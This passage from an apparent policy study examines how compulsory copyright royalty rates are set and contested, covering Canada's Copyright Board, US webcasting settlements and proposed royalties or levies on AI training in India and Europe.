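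Canada began reforming its Copyright Board in 2018. The government raised the Board's budget by more than 30 percent, and amendments that took effect in April 2019 introduced case managers and required societies to file earlier and for longer periods. Canada Gazette's *Time Limits in Respect of Matters Before the Copyright Board Regulations* (2020) requires the Board to decide within 12 months of the last day for submissions if there is a hearing, or before the tariff takes effect if there isn't. The Board can extend either deadline in exceptional circumstances.

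The Copyright Board of Canada's *2024-25 Departmental Results Report* (2025) shows that, by the Board's own measure, every tariff decision in the previous three years met the legal requirements. But in a contested case, the 12-month period for a decision starts only when submissions end, and that date can move. In 2025 SOCAN, which collects performance royalties for songwriters, asked for more time one day before a deadline that the Board had already extended. The Board agreed and counted the 12 months from the new date (Copyright Board of Canada, 2025).

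The Copyright Board of Canada's decisions show mixed progress. Its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) describes two tariffs that the Board approved without hearings, at least four months before they took effect. In December 2024, however, the Board approved a tariff for the public broadcaster's internet services from 2014 to 2018, almost six years after that period ended. Its chief executive hopes that by August 2029 most of the tariffs it approves will cover future periods. The television retransmission tariff for 2014 to 2018 was in court for the third time, according to Excess Copyright's *The Latest From Canada's Copyright Board* (2025).

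The Bombay High Court took until 2022 to settle whether India's 2012 broadcasting license covered streaming. In *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a government-appointed committee on copyright and AI thought it might be unwise to wait for pending lawsuits to end. But its proposal would let courts review the royalty rates, so the final price could still depend on litigation.

### What an unknown price costs

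Uncertainty about rates costs companies money. The Canadian government's explanation of its deadlines lists cash that companies set aside for possible back payments, extra legal fees, and digital services that companies delay or never launch. The delayed and abandoned services may be the most serious effect, and they are the hardest to measure because nobody can count the businesses that did not start. Companies can still grow during a rate dispute, as Spotify and its competitors did throughout the American one, so a witness exaggerated in telling Canada's Parliament that "no one can build a business without knowing" the rates (testimony on openparliament.ca).

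The reserves are easier to estimate. Suppose a service had revenue of $10 million a year from 2018 to 2022 and paid 10.5 percent of it throughout. If only the revenue test mattered, the final rates would have added $90,000 to its bill for 2018 and $460,000 for 2022. Over the five years, it would have owed an extra $1.38 million, or nearly 14 percent of a year's revenue, and it could not have charged its former subscribers more to cover that.

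Amazon or Google can afford a bill like that. A small company that saves for it has less to spend on growth than competitors that don't, but if it spends the money instead, the bill could ruin it. If it goes bankrupt before paying, songwriters may never be paid. Delay also hurts small publishers and songwriters, who are less able than large publishers to borrow against royalties of unknown size.

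### Faster decisions and their costs

A deadline shortens only the stage it covers. In de Beer's data, Canadian cases with hearings took just over three years to reach the hearing and almost 1.3 years more to reach a decision. A 12-month limit on the second stage would have saved about four months or slightly more on average, and much more in the slowest cases, where the Board took up to three years. Some participants in the Canadian consultation wanted a 24-month limit on the whole process. Others, including the Board, feared that rigid deadlines would lead to unfair procedures and more court challenges. The American streaming case supports their concern. Reopening the evidence in 2017 would have delayed the decision, probably by months, but not reopening it contributed to a second round that lasted three years.

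Interim rates allow payments to continue while a case is pending. The simplest interim rate is the old one, which needs no hearing but gives the side that benefits from it a reason to prolong the case. Charging interest on later corrections would weaken that incentive. Making services pay the disputed amount into a protected account would also protect songwriters if a service went bankrupt, but it would tie up as much of the service's cash as a reserve would. Interim rates can also come late. In May 2024 the Canadian Board issued interim television retransmission tariffs for 2019 to 2023, a period that had already ended.

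Shorter rate periods would let judges respond sooner to new products, but only if cases became much faster. With two-year periods, the judges would have had to open a case for 2022 and 2023 in January 2020, seven months before the court threw out the rates for 2018. Each case would also need its own witnesses and economic models, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Canada chose longer periods partly to reduce the number of cases.

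Automatic adjustment avoids most of this expense. The Canadian government expected the Board to skip hearings for unopposed renewals that change little except for inflation, and the Board has since published guidelines for calculating inflation adjustments. But an index cannot be used to determine how much of a bundle's price belongs to music. To address such questions, a regulator could let either side reopen the rate after a specified event, such as a new kind of plan reaching a tenth of subscribers. This would shorten the wait for a new case, but the parties could dispute whether the event had happened, and no company could rely on a rate for the full five years. A business deciding whether to invest might prefer a predictable rate, even if it is somewhat outdated.

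## Lobbying, settlements and rates rewritten by Congress

A company that dislikes an official rate can negotiate a settlement with the other side or persuade Congress to change the law, without waiting for the next case. Webcasters did both between 2002 and 2009, and Pandora and many smaller stations paid rates that no judge had chosen.

### Two ways around an official rate

A private contract replaces the official rate only between the companies that sign it. A settlement in a rate case can apply to everyone if the Copyright Royalty Judges adopt it, but they can no longer do so once they have decided the case. SoundExchange then needs authority from Congress to offer webcasters a different rate on behalf of all copyright owners, as Yeh (2009) explains in *Statutory Royalty Rates for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings*.

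Both methods favor parties that are few and well organized. Suppose a rule change would move $10 million a year from 100,000 songwriters to one streaming service. The service could spend $1 million on lawyers and lobbyists and still gain $9 million in the first year. Each songwriter would lose $100 a year, too little to justify hiring anyone. The songwriters could hire a lawyer together, but one who contributed nothing would benefit just as much from a win. A trade association gets around this by collecting dues, although its officers then decide which deals to accept, and they may listen most to the members who pay the most.

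Webcasters were mostly small businesses, but they had an advantage that few small businesses have. They could ask their listeners to write to Congress.

### The 2002 rates and the first rescue

In June 2002, the Librarian of Congress halved the arbitrators' webcasting rate to 0.07 cents a play and added 8.8 percent for server copies. The rates applied back to October 1998, and *Copyright Law* (Jeweler, 2003) gives October 20, 2002 as the deadline for paying the arrears. A station that had played 15 songs an hour to an average audience of 1,000 since 1998 would have owed more than $380,000.

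The record labels and a group of webcasters both appealed, but the court did not uphold the rates until January 2005. Congress moved faster. In July 2002 Representative Jay Inslee introduced an unsuccessful bill to exempt small businesses from the royalty until a new panel could set rates under the policy-factor standard. In September, Representative James Sensenbrenner proposed suspending the new rates for six months. The labels and the small webcasters then negotiated around the clock and agreed on terms within two weeks. Sensenbrenner told the House that his bill had "placed a burr under the saddle" of both sides.

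The House passed those terms as a 30-page amendment, but the Senate left for recess without voting on it. The version that became law in December, the *Small Webcaster Settlement Act of 2002* (U.S. Congress, 2002), set no rates but gave SoundExchange until December 15 to sign an agreement that would bind every owner of recordings. SoundExchange did not have to negotiate, but any agreement with small commercial webcasters had to base the royalty on their revenue, their expenses or both.

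SoundExchange reported a deal two days before the deadline. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Notification of Agreement Under the Small Webcaster Settlement Act of 2002* (2002) sets out the terms. For 2003 and 2004, a small webcaster owed 10 percent of its first $250,000 in revenue and 12 percent of the rest, or 7 percent of its expenses if that was more. The expense test meant a station with almost no income still paid something. A station with revenue of $100,000, expenses of $120,000 and an average audience of 1,000 would have paid $10,000 a year instead of about $100,000.

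The deal was less useful to the smallest stations because it had a minimum fee of $2,000 a year, or $5,000 for stations with revenue above $50,000. A hobbyist with an average of ten listeners would have owed only about $1,000 at the Librarian's rate. A webcaster that chose the deal also gave up its right to take part in the arbitration for 2003 and 2004.

Congress recorded in the Act that neither side believed the terms were close to fair, or close to what a willing buyer and seller would have agreed to. It attributed the terms partly to "political circumstances" and made no finding about whether the Librarian's rate was reasonable.

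The deal came too late for some stations. Reid cites an estimate by William Fisher, a law professor, that about a third of webcasters shut down after the 2002 rates. Some would probably have closed anyway, since few webcasters were earning much, but a large bill for past years would have been hard for any of them to pay.

### The 2007 decision

The judges decided the rates for 2006 to 2010 in March 2007. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Digital Performance Right in Sound Recordings and Ephemeral Recordings* (2007) shows that the hearing was uneven. SoundExchange called 14 witnesses in its main case, including label executives, musicians and an MIT economist. The small commercial webcasters called one, Kurt Hanson, who ran the internet station AccuRadio. They asked to pay 5 percent of revenue. The large webcasters proposed several options, including 0.025 cents a play. SoundExchange wanted the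 greater of 30 percent of revenue or a charge per play rising from 0.08 to 0.19 cents.

The judges adopted SoundExchange's proposed charge per play but not its proposed charge of 30 percent of revenue. They relied on Adam Jaffe, an economist who testified for the webcasters, in reasoning that a charge per play depends directly on how much music a service uses, while revenue also depends on things unrelated to music. They also thought revenue would be hard to define and audit.

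Hanson argued that small companies in a new industry needed a percentage rate. The judges replied that he had offered no evidence for this and no way to tell a small webcaster from a large one. They wrote that they "cannot guarantee a profitable business to every market entrant." Their position was reasonable under the willing buyer/willing seller standard.

The table shows the official rates for commercial webcasters, including server copies, and the annual bill for a station that plays 15 songs an hour to an average audience of 1,000. The rates from 2011 come from the Copyright Royalty Board's *Final Determination After Remand of Rates and Terms for Royalty Years 2011-2015*.

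| Years | Cents per play | Annual bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2005 | 0.076 | $100,000 |
| 2006 | 0.08 | $105,000 |
| 2007 | 0.11 | $145,000 |
| 2008 | 0.14 | $184,000 |
| 2009 | 0.18 | $237,000 |
| 2010–2011 | 0.19 | $250,000 |
| 2012–2013 | 0.21 | $276,000 |
| 2014–2015 | 0.23 | $302,000 |

The 2006 rate was only about 5 percent higher than the old one. But small webcasters had been paying a share of revenue instead, and that option had expired. The station with $100,000 in revenue went from owing $10,000 to owing $105,000, and would owe $250,000 by 2010 if its audience stayed the same.

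The judges also set a minimum fee of $500 a year for each channel, with no upper limit. This made sense for a station with one or two channels, but Pandora and some other large services had thousands because they let listeners create their own. A service with 10,000 channels could have owed at least $5 million a year, however little music it played.

### The campaign and the settlement laws

Webcasters formed a coalition called SaveNetRadio, and many stations joined a "Day of Silence" on June 26, 2007. More than 100 members of Congress cosponsored a bill by Inslee and Representative Donald Manzullo to cancel the judges' decision. The bill would have let a webcaster pay either 7.5 percent of revenue or 0.33 cents for each hour one person listened. At 15 songs an hour, the hourly charge comes to 0.022 cents a song, less than a third of the 2002 rate. Large companies such as Yahoo and AOL could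 have chosen the hourly charge too, so SoundExchange had good reason to call the bill a windfall for them.

The bill never passed, but negotiations had already begun. In May 2007, at the request of a House subcommittee, SoundExchange offered to continue the old percentages through 2010 for webcasters with revenue below $1.25 million. More than twenty webcasters had accepted a version of this offer by September. The offer covered only recordings by SoundExchange's members, so webcasters still owed the full rate for any other independent music they played.

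Critics also said the offer would keep small webcasters from growing. A station that earned $1.25 million in 2010 from 400 million plays would have owed $145,000 under the percentages and $760,000 at the official rate. A little more revenue could therefore have moved it to the official rate and multiplied its royalty bill by about five.

In August 2007 SoundExchange and several large webcasters agreed to cap the minimum fee at $50,000 a year per service, and in return the webcasters promised to report every song they played and to discuss ways of dealing with software that records internet radio. The D.C. Circuit refused to delay the new rates and upheld them in July 2009. But it struck down the minimum fee per channel, because the fee could be enormous for some businesses and tiny for others depending on what counted as a channel. In 2014 the Copyright Royalty Judges upheld the $500 minimum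 for noncommercial webcasters, according to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Digital Performance Right in Sound Recordings and Ephemeral Recordings* (2014).

In September 2008, both chambers of Congress passed the Webcaster Settlement Act within five days of its introduction. Like the final version of the 2002 law, it let SoundExchange make deals that would bind all copyright owners, this time with a deadline of February 15, 2009. Another act in the summer of 2009 gave the parties 30 more days.

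The broadcasters' association agreed to pay 0.15 cents a play for streaming its members' stations in 2009, rising to 0.25 cents in 2015. Its members paid less than the official rate at first but more in the later years, for which the judges had not yet set a rate when the association made the deal. Through 2015, webcasters that transmitted less than 5 million listener-hours of music a month could keep the percentage terms of 2003 and 2004.

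Pandora chose a separate deal for companies that earned nearly all their money from streaming. In 2010, the deal charged 51 percent of the judges' rate, or about 9.7 cents per 100 plays. By 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service, Pandora owed 14 cents per 100 plays or 25 percent of its revenue, whichever was greater. The judges' rate that year was 23 cents per 100 plays.

| Revenue per 100 plays | Royalty under Pandora's deal | Royalty at the official rate |
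|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.14 (28% of revenue) | $0.23 (46% of revenue) |
| $0.80 | $0.20 (25%) | $0.23 (29%) |
| $1.00 | $0.25 (25%) | $0.23 (23%) |

The deal reduced Pandora's royalties while its advertising income was low and gave labels and performers a share of any later success. Nobody can know whether Pandora would have failed without it. But at the official rate, a company that earned 50 cents per 100 plays would have owed almost half its revenue for recordings, before paying songwriters or employees.

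These deals also helped SoundExchange, because webcasters that accepted them had to stay out of the case setting rates for 2011 to 2015, leaving fewer to argue for a lower official rate.

### The small stations after 2015

The settlements expired at the end of 2015. The judges had just set a new rate of 0.17 cents a play for services without subscriptions. Pandora welcomed the change because, although the new rate was higher than its old charge of 0.14 cents, it no longer faced the charge of 25 percent of revenue. The trade site RAIN News estimated that some small webcasters would pay 8 to 14 times as much in royalties as before. Their supporters asked Congress to make the old terms permanent or to exempt small services altogether.

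Congress did not pass a fourth settlement law, likely in part because small webcasters had lost their allies. In 2007, small webcasters, Yahoo, AOL and National Public Radio had all fought the same decision. By 2016 the largest webcaster was satisfied, and public and college radio had negotiated their own agreements. Stations backed by an organization still tend to get separate terms. In March 2026 the Copyright Royalty Board announced separate rules for educational webcasters, certain public radio stations, commercial broadcasters and the Educational Media Foundation, a religious broadcaster.

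Royalties grew despite the discounts. SoundExchange collected $20 million in 2005 and $773 million in 2014, although these totals include satellite radio and other services. Some of that growth came from Pandora, which paid a lower price on many more plays.

### Two settlements in 2022

In August 2022, the publishers and streaming services settled the rates for 2023 to 2027 at 15.1 percent of revenue, rising to 15.35 percent. They had spent more than six years on their previous case. The judges had confirmed 15.1 percent for 2022 weeks earlier, so the settlement added at most a quarter of a percentage point, or three cents a month on a $12 subscription.

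That result suggests the parties were predicting the judges' decision rather than discovering what music was worth. The settlement saved both sides another long hearing, but nobody tested its terms against evidence from opponents. The terms included the rules on bundles that Spotify used in 2024 to reduce the royalties it paid, and they bound songwriters who had no part in the talks.

The proposed settlement for records and downloads was more one-sided. The publishers' association and the major record companies agreed to leave the royalty at 9.1 cents a song through 2027, which The Trichordist counts as a freeze of 21 years. Songwriters objected, including George Johnson, who represented himself in the case. In 2022 the judges rejected the agreement, partly because the largest music companies own both publishers and record labels.

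Such a company has little reason to push for a higher royalty. Suppose it sells a record with twelve of its own publisher's songs, and the publisher passes 75 percent of royalties on to songwriters. A rise of 3 cents a song costs the company's label 36 cents a record. Its publisher receives the 36 cents but keeps only 9, so the company loses 27 cents. An independent publisher would want the increase.

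The parties then proposed a new settlement of 12 cents a song, adjusted for inflation. By 2027 songwriters and publishers will receive 13.6 cents a song, 49 percent more than under the freeze. A few objectors changed the result because the law lets the judges reject a settlement if a participant objects, and because inflation is easy to prove. An objection that required a rival economic model would have been much more expensive.

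### The settlement for 2028

The proposed settlement on records and downloads for 2028 to 2032 keeps the 12-cent formula. Four participants on the copyright owners' side declined to join it: Johnson, the Songwriters Guild of America, World Collections and Eight Mile Music. The Trichordist complains that they received an almost finished proposal instead of a chance to negotiate.

The blog also asks why the parties would "go back" to 12 cents when the 2027 rate is 13.6. But they would not be cutting the rate to 12 cents if they keep the existing formula, which multiplies 12 cents by the rise in prices since 2022. If prices rise another 3 percent, the formula gives

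12 cents × 337.511 × 1.03 ÷ 298.012 = 14.0 cents.

Adding 3 percent to 13.6 cents gives the same result. The rate would drop only if the parties also replaced the 2022 price index with a later one.

The stronger objection is that 12 cents was too low to begin with. The Society of Composers & Lyricists, which represents about 4,000 composers, lyricists, songwriters and music owners, has requested 15.6 cents to roughly restore the royalty's 2006 value. If the 9.1-cent rate had risen with consumer prices since then, it would be about 15.2 cents in 2027. Adjusting for inflation is a clear way to set a rate, but it assumes the 2006 rate was right.

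The songwriters Helienne Lindvall, David Lowery and Blake Morgan argue that the judges have no evidence that the settlement is reasonable, apart from the fact that large organizations signed it. They do not necessarily say it is unreasonable. Two other commenters, Kevin Casini and Kaila Coleman, say the judges should look at the revival of vinyl and the increased value of song catalogs.

Demanding a full economic record would defeat the purpose of settling. The judges could ask for less, such as an explanation of why 12 cents is still the right base and a list of the signatories that own both labels and publishers. The list matters because a deal between a buyer and a seller is good evidence of a fair price only if they have opposing interests.

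### Merges and the case for private collectives

Robert Merges argued in *Contracting into Liability Rules* (1996) that private organizations can price and license rights better than Congress can through a compulsory license. When companies repeatedly need permission from the same owners, the owners have a reason to form a collective such as ASCAP and license all their rights together. People who know the industry set the prices and can change them when the business changes. A price set by statute is a political bargain. Any group that benefits from it will lobby to keep it, and legislators need a new majority to change it.

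The two-cent royalty is the best example, since it lasted from 1909 until 1978 while publishers and record companies adapted the license's other terms in private contracts. The cable television formula also supports his argument, because it still depends on rules the FCC repealed in 1980. Webcasting fits less well. Congress intervened in 2002, 2008 and 2009, and the rates webcasters actually paid kept changing, so their problem was uncertainty about what they would owe.

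A private collective can also abuse its market power, which is why a court settles ASCAP's fee disputes. Merges's collectives may therefore need a public authority to supervise their prices, and that authority would face many of the same problems as the Copyright Royalty Judges.

SoundExchange's 2007 voluntary offer to webcasters was also limited, because it could not cover recordings whose owners had not joined SoundExchange. The 2002 and 2009 deals covered every owner because Congress had made them binding. Without a compulsory license, a webcaster would also have had to find each owner outside SoundExchange, and any of them could have refused. The license let webcasters keep streaming while the two sides argued about price.

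The compulsory license also affected each side's bargaining power. In 2009 SoundExchange could walk away from the talks and collect the official 0.18 cents a play. Pandora could not demand a lower price, but it could go back to Congress or threaten to close, which would leave SoundExchange with nothing from Pandora. A collective did adapt the price, as Merges would expect, but under a compulsory license and with legislators watching.

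### García's work on private deals

Kristelia García, another law professor, studies companies that negotiate their own deals instead of relying on compulsory licenses. Her *Penalty Default Licenses* (2014) centers on a 2012 agreement between the radio company Clear Channel, now iHeart, and Big Machine, an independent label. Clear Channel agreed to pay Big Machine when its FM and AM stations played the label's recordings, although the law did not require it to. The agreement also covered online plays, for which Clear Channel would otherwise have owed the official rate.

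García thinks uncertainty explains this. Congress might one day make FM stations pay for recordings, and the online rate might keep rising as listeners moved to the internet. Clear Channel agreed to FM payments it didn't owe in return for more predictable online costs, and Big Machine got money from FM radio without waiting for Congress. García calls a license that pushes parties into such deals a "penalty default," a legal fallback they dislike enough to negotiate an alternative. On this view, an awkward license can be useful because it encourages private agreements.

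*Super-Statutory Contracting* (2020) describes copyright owners who obtain more protection by contract than the statute gives them. An official rate caps only what an owner can charge for the licensed use, and a user may pay more for a package that also includes certainty or rights outside the license. Spotify's recent contracts with music publishers, which cover videos and lyrics, are a similar case.

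These deals are mostly available to parties worth negotiating with. Warner signed one with Clear Channel in 2013, and independent labels reached theirs with Pandora in 2014 as a group, through Merlin. A hobbyist with ten listeners has nothing to offer Warner, so an unattractive license penalizes that station, which has no realistic alternative to paying the official rate.

Performers can also lose from direct deals, because the statute no longer guarantees their share. Under the compulsory license, the featured artist gets 45 percent of the royalty and other musicians and singers get 5 percent, after SoundExchange deducts its costs. Under a direct deal, the featured artist's share depends on the contract with the label. A lower total price could still benefit an artist whose songs get more plays.

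Private deals also affect companies outside them. In the case that set rates for 2016 to 2020, SoundExchange tried to exclude Pandora's and Clear Channel's agreements because they reflected the 2009 settlement, which Congress had barred as evidence. Pandora and Clear Channel replied that every available contract reflected it to some degree. The Register of Copyrights ruled that the judges could consider the agreements. If she had ruled the other way, a law meant to encourage compromise would have kept the judges from considering most of the market evidence when they set rates.

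### Capture or correction

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. Reid argues that established music and radio companies shaped the digital copyright laws to hold back competitors, and that webcasters had little say when Congress drafted them. The exemption for FM stations supports her argument. Congress's later actions support it less, because they repeatedly helped the new companies against the record labels. Congress had also helped satellite carriers in 1999, when it cut the rates arbitrators had set for them.

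The judges' decisions are better evidence that they depend on what the parties show them than that they favor one industry. Their 2007 charge per play matched SoundExchange's proposal exactly, which could suggest capture, but they rejected its demand for 30 percent of revenue, and the small webcasters had given them almost nothing to use instead. In the case for 2016, SoundExchange asked for 25 cents per 100 plays or 55 percent of Pandora's revenue, Pandora asked for 11 cents, and the judges chose 17 cents. In 2022 they also refused a rate freeze that the largest publishers and labels had agreed on.

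It is harder to say whether Congress corrected a mistake. The minimum fee per channel was a mistake, but SoundExchange and the large webcasters had already capped it, and a court struck it down. The best evidence on the charge per play is the 2016 rate, which the judges set about a quarter below the 2015 official rate of 0.23 cents, using contracts that showed labels competing for plays. The lower rate suggests the earlier ones were too high, although the market had changed and the new rate was still above the 0.14 cents in Pandora's deal.

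Congress did not have that evidence in 2008. It responded to companies that said they would close, without investigating whether the judges had chosen the wrong price. That kind of pressure can weaken a good rate as easily as it can correct a bad one, and it did not help the small webcasters in 2016.

Settlements carry a greater risk of capture than contested cases, in which each side has a reason to expose the weaknesses in the other's evidence. When the main parties agree, they lose that reason, and the judges may hear objections only from people who have time to write them. The 9.1-cent freeze would have applied to every songwriter in the country if no one outside the deal had challenged it.

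## Proposals to make AI developers pay a government-set price

Developers train generative AI models on large collections of text, images, music and video, much of it copyrighted. None of the American compulsory licenses covers this use. Developers have signed contracts with some large copyright owners, such as News Corp and Shutterstock, but they have often used other people's work without permission. Officials, companies and campaigners in India, Europe and Australia have considered a general rule that would make developers pay instead. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

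### India's mandatory license

The most detailed plan comes from India. In April 2025 its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade appointed a committee on AI and copyright, which published *One Nation One License One Payment* that December. The committee proposed a compulsory license for training on any copyrighted work that a developer can lawfully access. Developers would still have to pay for access to paywalled works.

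The government would appoint another committee to set the price. Its members would include senior officials, experts in law, economics and technology, and one representative each from the royalty collecting body and the AI developers. It would review the rate every three years, and the rate could be challenged in court. The plan calls for a deadline on rate-setting because India's broadcasting rates have taken years to set.

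The royalty would be a percentage of the worldwide gross revenue, excluding taxes, that a developer earns from an AI system trained on protected works. The committee has not proposed a figure. It rejected a charge per use and the Shapley value because nobody has a proven way to trace what a complex model produces to the works it learned from. Under a revenue royalty, a start-up would also owe nothing until it sells something. India's information technology ministry suggested exempting companies below a revenue threshold, but most of the committee thought this unnecessary because a small company would owe little anyway.

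Even a low royalty rate is expensive when it applies to worldwide revenue. If a developer earns $10 billion worldwide, including $200 million in India, a 1 percent royalty costs $100 million, or half its Indian revenue. If ten countries had the same rule, the developer would owe 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

Companies that already sell AI systems trained on protected works would also have to pay. The committee calls this a correction, not a punishment, and argues that new developers would otherwise be at a disadvantage to established ones.

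A new nonprofit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money. Its members would be organizations of copyright owners, one for each class of work. Each developer would declare what kinds of work it had used, and the Collective would divide the payment among the classes in proportion to use. The member organizations would then pay every owner who had registered a work, including owners who were not members. The division would depend on how developers measure use. An hour of video takes up far more storage than a long book, so a measure based on file size would give most of the money to film and television.

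Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented. It wants developers to be free to train on any work they can lawfully access, including for commercial purposes, unless the owner opts out. Owners of freely accessible works would opt out with a machine-readable notice, and other owners through their contracts. The majority thought opt-outs would mainly help large companies, because small creators may not know how to opt out and cannot easily tell whether a developer has complied.

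The committee promised a second paper on who owns AI output and who is liable when it infringes copyright. The government had said the paper would appear by February 2026, but the committee had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The license does not depend on that paper, but the delay suggests that the whole project has slowed.

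The Delhi High Court has issued an interim order in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, describe it as the first Indian decision to consider whether training infringes copyright, and as a narrow escape for OpenAI. In August, a Hindustan Times opinion article, *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), warned developers not to read too much into the order because the final decision was still to come. If the courts hold that training needs no permission, developers will have less reason to accept a royalty.

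### The European Parliament's study

The Indian committee drew on Peukert (2025), *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study that the European Parliament commissioned for its Legal Affairs Committee. Peukert compares a compulsory license with private licensing, free use, and free use with an opt-out for owners. He recommends the compulsory license, with an independent authority setting the rate and reviewing it periodically.

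His model starts with the value of AI to its users:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of them that developers may use. The exponent γ, which he sets at 2.88, measures how much value AI loses when the available works do not represent the whole. The ratio μ compares the supply of new works with the supply needed to keep the training data current, and cannot exceed 1. The exponent m, set at 0.5, measures how much freshness matters.

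A royalty pays for new works but also raises the price of AI, so Peukert looks for the lowest royalty that keeps μ at 1. He fits the model to American data and gets these annual results, in billions of dollars.

| Rule | Consumers and AI firms | Creators, after their costs | Administration | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory license at the best rate | 99.0 | 0.003 | −0.2 | 98.8 |
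| Private licensing with equal bargaining power | 56.2 | 32.2 | −3.8 | 84.6 |
| Free use | 79.8 | 0 | 0 | 79.8 |
| Free use with an opt-out | 73.9 | 0 | 0 | 73.9 |

The second column helps explain why creators might prefer to negotiate. Under the compulsory license they receive about $2.2 billion but spend almost all of it producing the additional works. Under private licensing they net $32.2 billion. Peukert objects that payments above the cost of new works mostly raise prices for consumers.

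He calls the best royalty "modest," but his figures imply a high rate. AI firms pay creators about $2.2 billion and keep about $2.3 billion, so the royalty takes close to half their revenue. Consumers bear most of the cost, because the model assumes strong competition, in which firms have little profit to absorb it. By its price formula, a royalty of 50 percent multiplies the price of AI by

1 ÷ (1 − 0.988 × 0.5) = 1.98.

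Consumers still do well because, in the model, AI is worth far more to them than they pay for it. That value comes from a survey experiment in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis measured how much money Americans would accept to give up AI. Peukert puts revenue at only about $2.25 billion, an estimate based on OpenAI's worldwide revenue when that was $12 billion a year. AI companies now earn much more, so a far lower percentage would raise the same amount.

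The license's $19 billion lead over free use depends heavily on m. Peukert assumes that unpaid training reduces the supply of new works by 21.4 percent, which lowers μ to 0.786. Without that reduction, free use would be worth about $101.5 billion. Welfare rises with the square of A, so when m is 0.5 it falls in proportion to μ:

$101.5 billion × 0.786 = $79.8 billion.

If m were 0.1, the same loss of new works would do much less damage:

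$101.5 billion × 0.786^0.2 = $96.7 billion.

The license would still rank first, but by only about $2 billion. Peukert chose 0.5 by judgment, because there are no reliable measurements of how much AI depends on fresh material.

The 21.4 percent comes from Unsplash, a photography site where uploads fell after it released pictures for commercial AI research. Photographers mostly share their work there for free, so their reaction is weak evidence that a royalty would bring the missing pictures back. A royalty that didn't bring them back would raise prices without improving AI.

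The study's figure for the cost of new works is also doubtful. It starts from an estimate that a song cost $1.14 to produce in 2011 and adjusts for inflation to get $1.64, which seems far too low for a professional recording. If new works cost twice as much as the model assumes, its formulas require a royalty of roughly two-thirds of revenue.

Peukert says the numbers are illustrations and "not policy advice," and he offers an online version in which anyone can change the assumptions. He is more confident that setting the rate slightly too low does more harm than setting it slightly too high, because a low rate leaves too little money for new works, while a high one raises prices a little. But if administration is expensive or AI firms face little competition, the best rate could be close to zero.

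He also differs from the Indian committee on payment for past use. Paying for existing works cannot increase their number, so he would design the royalty to encourage future ones. The committee wants developers to pay for past use as a matter of fairness, which his model does not measure.

### Mistral's levy and Open Future's fund

EU law already lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right. Lawyers disagree about whether this exception covers AI training. Two proposals from 2026 would give developers a clearer right to train on public material in return for a charge.

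In March Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, proposed a levy on the revenue of every company that offers AI models commercially in Europe, wherever it is based. According to Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026), the money would go into a European fund for new content and the cultural sector. Developers that paid would not be liable for training on material accessible online. Columbia Gorge News reported that they could still make direct agreements with owners.

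Mensch's article did not specify a percentage, as ITdaily's *Mistral advocates for ‘content tax’ on AI companies* notes, and press reports give conflicting figures. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* gives 1 to 1.5 percent, while Torregano (2026), in *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture*, gives 3 to 5 percent. A company with €1 billion in revenue would owe €10 million at the lowest of these rates and €50 million at the highest.

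Mistral would have to pay the levy, but it would also avoid a large legal risk. Creators would gain less. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* notes that the money would support the arts without paying individuals for the use of their work. A novelist whose books had helped train a model might receive nothing, while a new film project received a grant. The French songwriters' society Sacem cautiously welcomed the idea, but producers preferred voluntary licenses.

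Open Future, a European think tank, published a more developed version, *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), on November 10. It would require companies that sell access to models trained on public content to pay a percentage of their EU revenue from that access into a single fund. Copyright owners could no longer opt out of training on publicly available works, but they could keep a work out by putting it behind a paywall or other access control. The charge would not cover AI systems that look up a news article to answer a question, and that use would still be licensed separately.

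Most of the fund would go to creators and other copyright owners through collecting societies. Authors and performers would be guaranteed a share of this money that they could not sign away. A smaller fixed share of the fund would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Researchers and developers who release models under open-source licenses would owe nothing unless someone sold access to the model.

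Open Future leaves some of the hardest details for discussion, including how to define an open model and how to divide the fund. Its announcement doesn't specify a percentage or name a body to set one. The think tank consulted Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs but takes sole responsibility for the proposal.

Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used set of free copyright licenses, wants a levy without any right to individual payment. Its *Key Issues* (2026) proposes putting the money into a fund to support open information. This would avoid the cost of matching payments to owners, but it would leave out most people who make a living from copyright.

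### The EU's undecided position

The European Parliament did not follow the study it had commissioned. In March 2026 it recommended that developers pay for using copyrighted material, including past use, but it rejected a global license for a flat-rate payment, ITPro reported. It preferred voluntary collective licensing.

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, has not chosen a method. In May it asked for evidence on how to pay creators better while making their work easier for AI companies to use, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules*. Open Future argues that these aims conflict as long as each owner and developer has to bargain separately. A more detailed consultation ran from September 29 to November 3, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).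 The Greek copyright organization OPI expects any legislative proposal to come in 2027, according to its *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform*.

Pressure for some kind of payment is growing. Germany and ten other countries called for new copyright rules in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that by December 3 the group had thirteen members and wanted the law to make AI companies pay creators. Either a compulsory license or compulsory bargaining could meet that demand.

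A text from the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which is separate from the EU, favors arbitration. In final-offer arbitration, each side names a price and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. If an owner asks for €10 million and a developer offers €2 million, the arbitrator cannot settle on €6 million, so each side has a reason to make a plausible offer. The method suits large publishers better than individuals, who could not afford a case against every developer.

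### Australia and the United States

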